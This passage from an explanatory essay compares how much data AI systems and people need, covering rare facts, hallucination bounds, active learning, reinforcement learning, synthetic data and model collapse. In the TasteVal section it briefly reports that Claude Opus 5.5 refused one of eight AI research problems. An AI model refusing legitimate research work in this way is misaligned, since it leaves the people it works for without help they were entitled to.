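Hutter also tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the different words appeared only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster because the text contains a finite number of different words. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" for deep learning, since neural networks generalise, but suspects it captures a true reason for the scaling laws.

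### Rare facts in language models

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a language model's knowledge of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

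People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, so these questions don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents had made the model more accurate.

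Collecting more web text might not help much, because a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in others. The number of relevant documents per question was strongly correlated across five collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how often each fact appeared. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, but after 100 exposures they could store only about 1. A birth date in these biographies is one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, so storing it takes about 8 parameters after 1,000 exposures and 16 after 100. A developer can therefore make up for some missing repetition with a larger model.

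Hutter's learner would need to read the date only once, so the hundreds of further exposures reflect how gradient descent stores facts.

Irrelevant text makes rare facts even harder to learn. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold if each fact appeared 100 times, but only 1.3-fold if it appeared 1,000 times. Marking the useful text, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold. So part of the difficulty with rare facts is that the training text doesn't indicate which facts are worth storing.

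### What current models know

One estimate of the model size needed to learn rare facts now looks far too pessimistic, at least for facts found in Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and checked whether it could supply the missing detail. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts.

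Yet without time to reason, the same models could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25 to 33 percent of the facts. Popular and rare facts differed by a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 points in recall. When the models could reason first, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For these models, rarity seems to make a fact hard to recall more often than it prevents them from storing it.

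Wikipedia is a favourable case because developers are likely to prioritise it in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on more obscure facts, using about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some questions were about computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. GPT-5.5 averaged 83 percent across the levels and Claude Fable 5 averaged 81, but the best scores on the most obscure level were only 22 to 28 percent. Those scores are low partly because Li assigned questions to levels according to which models could answer them. Li also counted refusals as failures, so the scores may underestimate how much cautious models have learned.

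Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models recalled no more of these facts than older ones of the same size. If recall had improved as fast as reasoning at a given size, scores would have risen by about 15 points a year. Better training methods have evidently improved skills much more than recall of arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to compress. Larger models did score higher, by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

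### From unseen facts to false answers

A model that lacks a fact may make one up, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the Good-Turing idea to prove a lower bound on how often this happens. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should give false answers about at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays.

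The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicates how many birthdays the data leave out. A good enough memory could store the ones that appear once, but no learner can work out a missing birthday from other people's. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things are true, still produces dates about as often as the training text does, so it has to guess the missing birthdays and gets them wrong 364 times out of 365.

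The full bound subtracts corrections from the 20 percent. For birthdays, these are about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 2 points with 100 million, plus a term for any miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so the bound is nearly exact for a learner with perfect memory.

The argument applies only to arbitrary facts. An earlier version of it, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), notes that the titles of published articles tend to appear many times in training data. There is therefore no statistical reason for a model to invent references, so any it does invent must have another cause.

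A model can also avoid false answers by saying it doesn't know, but then it no longer matches the training text. Kalai and colleagues blame common tests for discouraging this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose telling models to answer only if they are, say, 90 percent confident, and deducting nine points for each mistake. This would reduce the number of invented birthdays but wouldn't teach the model the real ones.

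### Proving that a car is safe

When accidents are rare, even checking what a system has learned takes a lot of data. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher. The 3/p rule gives this figure, with p = 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

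Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Cars as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet.

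Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish that the cars were safe before they went on sale. They estimated that testing would take tens or hundreds of years with the fleets of 2016. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but it would have to drive the same number of miles, and if a software update changes how the cars drive, miles from before the update are weaker evidence about the new version. Minor crashes are more frequent, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles, but someone then has to show that they predict deaths.

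### Looking facts up

A system may not need to learn rare facts if it can use retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the model's input. One document can then replace hundreds of exposures during training. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy was highest on questions about the rarest facts, the reverse of the usual pattern. Keyword search also helped most with questions about rare facts, although it was somewhat worse at finding the right paragraph for them.

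Retrieval fails if nobody has written the fact down or the search doesn't find it. Kalai and colleagues add that a model still has an incentive to guess after a failed search, and that searching may not help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word. Retrieval also can't make up for too few miles in a safety test, because no document records how often a new car will kill someone.

### Building rare cases from common parts

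Many rare cases combine common parts, which can reduce the data needed to learn them. Suppose a driving situation requires fog, a sharp bend and a fallen branch, and each independently occurs in one of every 100 examples. All three occur together in one of every million examples, so a learner needs about three million examples to be fairly sure of seeing the combination once. But those examples contain each part about 30,000 times, and a learner that can combine what it knows about the parts may handle the situation the first time it occurs.

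*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's memoriser with learners that discover reusable rules, using the kind of layered artificial language that Korchinski and colleagues studied. With three levels, ten symbols per level and ten pairs that can replace each symbol, the language has 100 million sentences. A memoriser would have to see most of them, while a learner that works out the rules needs on the order of 10,000 examples, after which its error falls steeply.

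Birthdays have no such parts, so this reply doesn't help with arbitrary facts. Not knowing a rare fact can also block otherwise ordinary reasoning. Anyone can work out that a poet who died in 1350 never used a typewriter, but only if they know when the poet died. *CoLoTa* (2025) tests language models on questions that require both common sense and obscure knowledge.

Combining knowledge of separate parts also fails when the parts interact. Two common medicines may each be safe alone but dangerous together, and records of patients who took only one of them would not show the danger. Similarly, fog might disable the sensor that a car relies on to detect fallen branches. In such cases the learner needs either examples of the combination or an understanding of how the parts interact.

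## Can a system learn from less by choosing or generating its own data?

A spam filter that learned from random mail needed 114 messages to determine whether "invoice" belonged on its list, while a filter that could write its own message and request its label needed one label. Theorists call the first approach passive learning and the second active learning. *Interactive Machine Learning* measures an active learner by its label complexity, the number of labels it requests.

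The capital-letters filter shows how many labels an active learner can save. Suppose some threshold separates spam from other mail perfectly, and the user tolerates an error rate of 0.1 percent. By the 3/p rule, a passive learner that sets its threshold at the lowest share of capitals it has seen in spam needs about 3,000 labelled messages to be 95 percent sure of meeting that target.

An active learner can use binary search. If messages are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent capitals, it requests the label of one with 50 percent, then one with 25 or 75 percent, depending on the answer. Each label halves the remaining range, so ten labels narrow the threshold to one of 1,024 intervals, each less than 0.001 of the full range. Both answers are equally likely each time, so every label provides one bit of information, whereas a passive learner could have predicted most of its 3,000 labels.

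### Why the unlabelled examples still matter

Real mail isn't spread evenly. If most messages have between 2.00 and 2.05 percent capitals, a threshold that is off by 0.05 percentage points could mislabel most of them. The learner therefore needs information about how the messages are distributed, which it can get from unlabelled mail.

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) describes how a learner can need fewer labels if it chooses which examples to have labelled. The learner collects about 3,000 unlabelled messages and sorts them by their share of capital letters. The labels switch from legitimate to spam at a single point in this order, which a binary search can find by requesting 12 labels. The learner then knows all the labels and has the same guarantee as the passive learner.

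So the system needs fewer labels but the same number of messages. That helps a lot when each label takes an expert's time and raw data are readily available, as with medical scans that a hospital already holds. It helps much less when collecting the raw data is the harder part.

Sometimes an active learner needs more raw data than a passive one. Dasgupta constructs a problem in which the most useful examples to ask about are rare. If they make up a share τ of the data, the learner has to look through about 1/τ unlabelled examples to find one. With fewer, it needs as many labels as a passive learner.

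*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) shows that this drawback is unavoidable for linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and label an item by whether the weighted total is above or below zero. If the data cover every direction from the origin and don't concentrate on any plane through it, a learner with an unlimited pool needs almost as few labels as one that can invent its own examples. But with three or more features, for any pool size fixed in advance, some distribution that meets both conditions forces the learner to request on the order of 1/ε labels, no better than passive learning.

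### When choosing stops helping

Dasgupta proves that how many labels a learner saves by choosing its examples depends on the pattern itself, which the learner doesn't know beforehand. For example, a filter might bin messages whose share of capitals lies within some range. If that range holds just over 0.1 percent of mail and the user again tolerates an error of 0.1 percent, nearly a thousand separate ranges of that size are possible. Until the learner finds a spam message, each "legitimate" answer rules out only one of them, so it needs about 500 labels to have even a 50 percent chance of finding the right one. If the range held a fifth of all mail, the learner would find a spam message after five random labels on average, and could then find the edges with two binary searches of about 12 labels each.

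Binary search also fails if a single label is false, because it then searches the wrong half and every later question is wasted. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves that when no hypothesis is perfect, active learning still reduces the main term in the number of labels for every hypothesis class. The ratio of the active learner's term to the passive learner's is proportional to the error rate of the best hypothesis. If the best filter errs on 10 percent of mail, an active learner needs very roughly a tenth as many labels as a passive one. However, both numbers quadruple when ε halves, so the saving is much smaller than the drop from 3,000 labels to 12.

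### Choosing experiments

Researchers face a similar choice when they decide which experiment to run next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems make this choice. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen a solution.

The system under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments and interprets the results. A second system, the Coder, writes the programs, runs them on a single NVIDIA H100 chip and reports back. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which keeps differences in programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

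Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits. The experts were first paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours, and they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each problem became the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

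Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, so the figure covers seven. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computation used, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

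A system learns nothing from an experiment whose result it can already predict, so it can save experiments by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. In accuracy, the best forecasts were about halfway between simply guessing that each score would equal the previous one and the limit set by random variation. More thinking between experiments may also help. When Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, although the confidence interval includes no gain.

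The problems suit AI systems in one respect, because the Researcher can get a quick and reliable score for each solution. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. In the transcripts they reviewed, models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. In the best human attempts, people began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely checked.

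None of the 540 classified model solutions contained a component new to the research literature. The human solutions didn't either, so the lack of novelty may be due as much to the 40-hour problems as to the models. The result concerns efficient choices among known methods.

### Learning from pass or fail

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Often the reward only records whether an attempt passed or failed. If a fraction p of attempts pass, the reward carries on average

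H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt. This is 1 bit when half the attempts pass, 0.47 bits when a tenth do, and 0.08 bits when 1 percent do. At one success in a million it is about 0.00002 bits, because the learner can predict nearly every result.

An attempt can also be very long. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take people about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 completed half the time. The paper's guess is that o3 generated about a million tokens per attempt, so training on such tasks would yield at most one bit per million tokens. A million tokens of ordinary text hold about 2.8 million bits of surprise for a model with Chinchilla's loss, though most of that is noise.

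When success is rare, a system has to find a success before it can reinforce it. Researchers call this search exploration. Suppose a task requires ten decisions in a row, each with ten options, and gives a reward only if all ten are right. There are 10 billion possible sequences, and each failure rules out one. If every sequence is equally likely to be the right one, any learner needs about 5 billion attempts on average. Each further decision multiplies that by ten. If the task instead signalled whether each decision was right, 100 attempts would be enough. Similarly, in the patterns that Abbe and colleagues studied, a network learns a staircase of parities far faster than a single long parity.

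*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a language model assigned words to categories. When only an exact match earned a reward, the average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 attempts. When answers close in meaning earned a graded reward, the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two scales aren't comparable, but only the graded reward gave the model something to learn from.

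### How pretraining makes success likely enough

Pretraining reduces the exploration needed by making good attempts more likely from the start. Suppose a pretrained model makes each of the ten decisions correctly 60 percent of the time, when guessing would get 10 percent. It then completes the whole sequence about once in 165 attempts, frequently enough for reinforcement to begin. If training raises accuracy on each decision to 80 percent, about one attempt in nine succeeds, and the rewards also become more informative.

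*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies this in a mathematical model where the learner can only sample answers from a pretrained system. The less likely that system is to produce near-optimal answers, the longer any algorithm must run. The amount of reward data needed isn't subject to the same limit, so this is another case where a learner can have enough data but too little computation to learn from it.

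Pretraining may also explain why reinforcement learning works so well on language models even though each reward carries very little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a model can go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, and sometimes improves markedly in ten. The essay, which its author labels speculative, suggests that pass-or-fail rewards carry few bits but that all of them concern success at the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern incidental details of the text. In support, it cites experience that training a model to predict the tokens of its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning.

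This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for the email company, where 5 bits were enough to pick one of 16 popular filters. A pretrained model may need only a few bits to select a behaviour it can already produce, but learning a language from pass-or-fail rewards would take far more bits. According to the essay, earlier systems that learned Atari games without pretraining needed millions of hours of play. It also says that exploration in general is far from solved, and that developers mostly avoid the problem by adding training data that resemble the tasks they care about.

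Developers can also adjust the difficulty of the tasks. A common method has a model make eight attempts at each task and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing when all eight pass or all eight fail. With a 1 percent success rate, all eight fail 92 percent of the time, while at 50 percent, all eight pass or all eight fail less than 1 percent of the time.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, therefore steered tasks towards a 50 percent success rate. When the model mostly failed a task, they had it continue from partway through one of its successful attempts, and when it mostly passed, from partway through a failed one. On software problems, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the performance of ordinary training twice as fast, and a 32-billion-parameter model 1.55 times as fast. The method still requires at least one success to start from.

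### What a model's own output can add

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data, in which a model produces many attempts and then trains on those that pass. More generally, synthetic data are training data that a model or simulator produces. They are cheap and unlimited in supply, but a theorem, the data processing inequality, limits the information they can contain.

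Let W be some fact about the world, D everything that went into a model, and O its output. The inequality is

I(W; O) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(W; O) is the mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about W from seeing O. The proof is short.

1. The model computes O from D, perhaps with some random choices of its own. Someone who already has D therefore learns nothing more about W from O.
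2. So D and O together carry exactly as much information about W as D alone.
3. O alone can't carry more than D and O together.

A hundred flips of an unknown coin provide about 2.7 bits of information about its chance of landing heads. Suppose a program uses them to estimate that chance at 53 percent, then simulates a million more flips from the estimate. The simulated flips contain at most the same 2.7 bits about the coin. A learner that treated them as real flips would calculate an uncertainty of about 0.05 percentage points, when the real uncertainty is about 5 points.

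The theorem doesn't rule out synthetic data helping, because a real model doesn't extract everything its data imply. One document might mention that Anna is Ben's mother, and another that Ben is Carla's father. Together they imply that Anna is Carla's grandmother, but a model that has read both may not infer this when asked how Anna and Carla are related. If someone generates a sentence stating the relationship and adds it to the training data, the model can learn it directly, though an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from the added sentence.

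Generated paraphrases could also supply some of the hundreds of varied repetitions that the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments needed to store a fact. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go beyond paraphrasing by training a model on the relations between documents in a collection, then using it to write a large new collection for further training. Ordinary pretraining mostly teaches a model how tokens within one document relate, so the new text can bring out connections between documents that the model would otherwise miss.

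A checker can also provide information about what it accepts. If it accepts 1 percent of a model's attempts, each accepted attempt provides 6.6 bits. The average over all attempts, including the failures, is the 0.08 bits given earlier. When the checker is a laboratory test, this information comes from the world, so D grows. When the checker is a program that applies known rules, those rules already determine every verdict, so the checker only saves the learner from working out the verdicts itself.

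### Games and proofs

The rules of chess contain everything a learner needs. Because AlphaZero always played against itself, its games stayed evenly matched as it improved. It also learned from much more than the final result of each game. At each position it searched ahead, and training moved the network's first guess towards the moves the search favoured.

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without human games, but it needed a huge number of its own. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, report that the full training runs took 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 140 million of Go. The chess run lasted nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero could produce games this quickly only because a computer can apply the rules of chess almost instantly.

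Mathematics has a similar checker in Lean, a language for writing proofs that lets a computer verify that each step follows from earlier ones. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came with a computer-checked Lean proof.

The proof added no information in the information-theoretic sense, because the axioms of mathematics already implied the result, but it gave mathematicians and AI systems the answer to a question that had been open since 1999. Proofs also suit trial and error because a system can check a lemma, an intermediate result, before finishing the whole proof, much like the version of the ten-decision task that signals whether each decision is right.

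A Lean check confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, and the check doesn't show which theorems are worth proving. Most questions about the world have no such checker. A medical AI could generate a million imaginary drug trials, but without real patients there would be no way to know which had the right outcome.

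### Does training on synthetic data make models collapse?

Errors can build up when models train on one another's output without a checker. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. Later generations got worse, an effect they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

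When models train on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of 1,000 documents, and each generation of models reproduces every fact at exactly the rate in its training data, without the mistakes that real models add. The next 1,000 documents have a 37 percent chance of omitting the fact. Once it is gone, no later generation can recover it, and the chance that it has vanished reaches about 84 percent by the tenth generation.

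The result drew wide attention because AI-generated text was spreading across the web, but the main experiment tested an extreme case, in which each generation's text entirely replaced the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 percent of the original data in every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, where new synthetic data are added to the existing data. They calculated the effect for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. If each generation's data replace the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the i-th generation's data make up 1/i of the total and add about 1/i² to the error. These terms sum to no more than π²/6, so the error stays below 1.65 times its original level. In their experiments,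 language models and image and molecule generators also did not collapse when the original data were kept alongside the synthetic data.

A model that avoids collapse may still stop improving. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows, again for regression, that if a fixed share of the training data, even a small one, comes from a flawed generator, the error can stop falling however much data a developer adds. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that checking the generated data helps here too. In its experiments on matrix calculations and news summaries, models got worse when they trained on unfiltered generated data, but even an imperfect checker could prevent this.

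These later results suggest that synthetic text on the web is unlikely to cause a general collapse as long as developers keep their older human text and filter what they add. They also show that unchecked synthetic text is a poor substitute for new human text.

### Learning to predict without any natural data

In September 2026, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Stanford tested how much a model could learn with no natural training data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, they trained two networks together, both starting from random parameters. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can express any computation, and the learner trains to predict each next byte of the programs' output.

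The generator needs a reward for programs that teach the learner something. Cowsik and colleagues chose to reward output that would change the learner's parameters in the same directions as its recent training. Output that the learner has mastered would barely change them, and noise should change them in unrelated directions. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program could earn that reward by inserting random bytes.

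They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its loss fell as a power law in the computation spent on self-play. For most kinds of data, the exponents were comparable to those of models trained directly on such data. Given enough examples in its input, the learner could also reverse strings and look up items in a list almost perfectly.

A learner that trained on random programs in the same language improved much more slowly than one that trained on chosen programs. Cowsik and colleagues found no program that produced the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric sequence among 164 million random ones, whereas the generator had found programs for both by round 512. Compared with a learner trained on output from artificial grammars, the self-play learner did better on images, music and speech but worse on text and code.

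To explain the results, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term of the Chinchilla formula in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here D_c is the amount of contingent information (facts about a particular world), and D_u is the amount of universal structure (such as copying, repetition and nesting). Self-play can increase only D_u, so the contingent term stays fixed and the loss levels off at a higher value than it would with natural data. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. If so, developers could replace some of their text with computation. But the exponents describe only how quickly the loss approaches its final value, which is higher with self-play.

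The experiment is consistent with the data processing inequality. An ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction would gain nothing from self-play because it already considers every program, but a limited learner gains by finding useful patterns in advance. Neither could learn someone's birthday through self-play. According to Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026), the researchers stressed that the method can't teach facts about the real world.

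The learner wasn't completely isolated from natural data, since Cowsik and colleagues used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models. Cowsik and colleagues also have not tested whether self-play would help a model that has already learned from natural text, which is the case that matters most to a developer who is running out of such text.

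## How much more data does AI need than people do?

A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train leading models, and calls the difference close to a million-fold. The ratio is 50,000 for ten trillion tokens and reaches a million at 200 trillion. A word is about 1.3 tokens, so counting both in tokens lowers these ratios by roughly a quarter.

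Patel also compares how people and AI learn to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's total includes the 16 years of physical experience before the first lesson. As a rough check, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. The table assumes an average of 25 miles an hour.

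| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Hours driven | 8 million | 400 million |
| Compared with 20 hours of practice | 400,000 times | 20 million times |
| Compared with every waking hour up to age 16 | 86 times | 4,300 times |

Miles driven are only a rough measure of training data, because a company may discard most of its recordings, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. But the choice of what to count as the teenager's data changes the answer by a factor of nearly 5,000, more than the choice between the two companies does.

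### The same grammar test for people and models

A fairer comparison tests people and models on the same task and counts how much language each has seen. BLiMP, a common test of English grammar, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and their pooled answers score 96 percent.

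In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested small open models called Pythia during training. Two of them scored 74 and 80 percent after reading about 230 billion words. A child has heard about 100 million words by age 13, so the models had read about 2,300 times as much. Saldaña Ulloa puts the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times but treats the comparison as illustrative only. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives the same range for language models in general.

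The models were trained on 230 billion words in total, but they may have needed far fewer to reach those scores. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests this by having researchers train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the results. The best model on BLiMP, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent with 10 million words and 86 percent with 100 million. It learns by filling in missing words as well as by predicting the next one. Even GPT-2, an ordinary next-word predictor from 2019, scored 75 percent with 100 million words, about the same as the smaller Pythia model.

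These models train on the same text several times. GPT-2 made ten passes, so it processed about a billion words, still 230 times fewer than Pythia. On this test, most of the thousandfold gap therefore exists because developers use plentiful text when a model needs much less. The remaining gap is harder to measure because none of the small models reaches the human score. Children seem to have adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words.

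The models do much worse on constructions that are rare in speech to children. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, even though moving the first would be a simpler rule. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to learn the correct rule. On a benchmark of these rare constructions, GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

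Bazin and colleagues conclude that models still need more data than people get to score consistently high. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether its 4.3 million words of training data came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. To Bazin and colleagues, this suggests that children and language models learn in different ways, but they don't take it as proof that children are born knowing rules of grammar.

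Other abilities also need more text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models limited to 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but did worse on language-understanding tasks. The organisers looked into testing understanding by prompting the models, without further training on each task, but concluded that models trained on so little text don't develop reliable in-context learning. They cite evidence that the mechanism behind it forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 20 to 40 times what a child hears by age 13.

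*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth challenge, which keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in May was 80.75 percent. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September an AI system, Qiushi Engine, led the 10-million-word track with a model it had developed through its own experiments. Ten leading entries in that track scored 67 to 73 percent on BLiMP and 36 to 41 percent on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gets 37.5 percent.

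These BLiMP scores are lower than GPT-BERT's. One reason may be that the rules have limited how many times a model can train on the same text since 2025. The overall ranking also covers nine measures, so entrants have less reason to concentrate on grammar.

### Did evolution do the training?

One objection to all these ratios is that a baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a network starts with random parameters. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, because it has about three billion base pairs and each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which allows a byte per pair.) A leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 synapses and can't specify their strengths one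 by one. Patel concludes that evolution probably supplied good settings for learning and good goals to learn from, and that the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime.

This argument rules out an inherited copy of a trained network, but useful prior knowledge can be much smaller. Finzi and colleagues' formula gives a very rough estimate of only 11 gigabytes of learnable structure in 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The genome is about a fifteenth of that size, although only part of it concerns the brain. A little inherited knowledge can also greatly reduce the amount of data needed, as prior knowledge did for the spam filter.

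A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much people rely on what they already know. Players normally finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and spikes, players took more than 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. Most of the disguises had little effect on a learning program that didn't use prior knowledge. The experiment doesn't separate what people inherit from what they learn in childhood, but either way, a comparison that counts only minutes of play leaves out most of the person's preparation.

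Patel replies that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each new skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI developers hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and a model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

This is a stronger argument than the ratio of total words, because both learners start with a broad education. But it leaves out in-context learning. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once, so it learns at least as quickly as a person does. The model loses that knowledge when the text leaves its input, whereas a person can remember it and build on it for years. Models need the large amounts of expert data to make a skill permanent and reliable.

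### Do the senses make up the difference?

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Patel estimates that counting this sensory data would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total were 100 billion, a model trained on ten trillion tokens would have had only 100 times as much data as a person.

By another estimate, a child takes in more data than an AI system does. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over the waking hours of 12 years, that is more than ten times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands because there is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens. Much of what the eye sends is predictable, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next, so the number of bits greatly overstates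 how much a child can learn from them.

Patel replies that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Vision seems to supply nearly all the sensory bits, so if quantity were what mattered, blindness should severely impair learning in general, and it doesn't. This is good evidence that the volume of sensory data doesn't explain the gap. It doesn't show that a person could learn equally well from text alone, because blind and deaf people still handle objects, move around and talk with others. They can also ask questions when they don't understand something, which may save them many examples, as it does for an active learner.

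### Bigger brains and broader models

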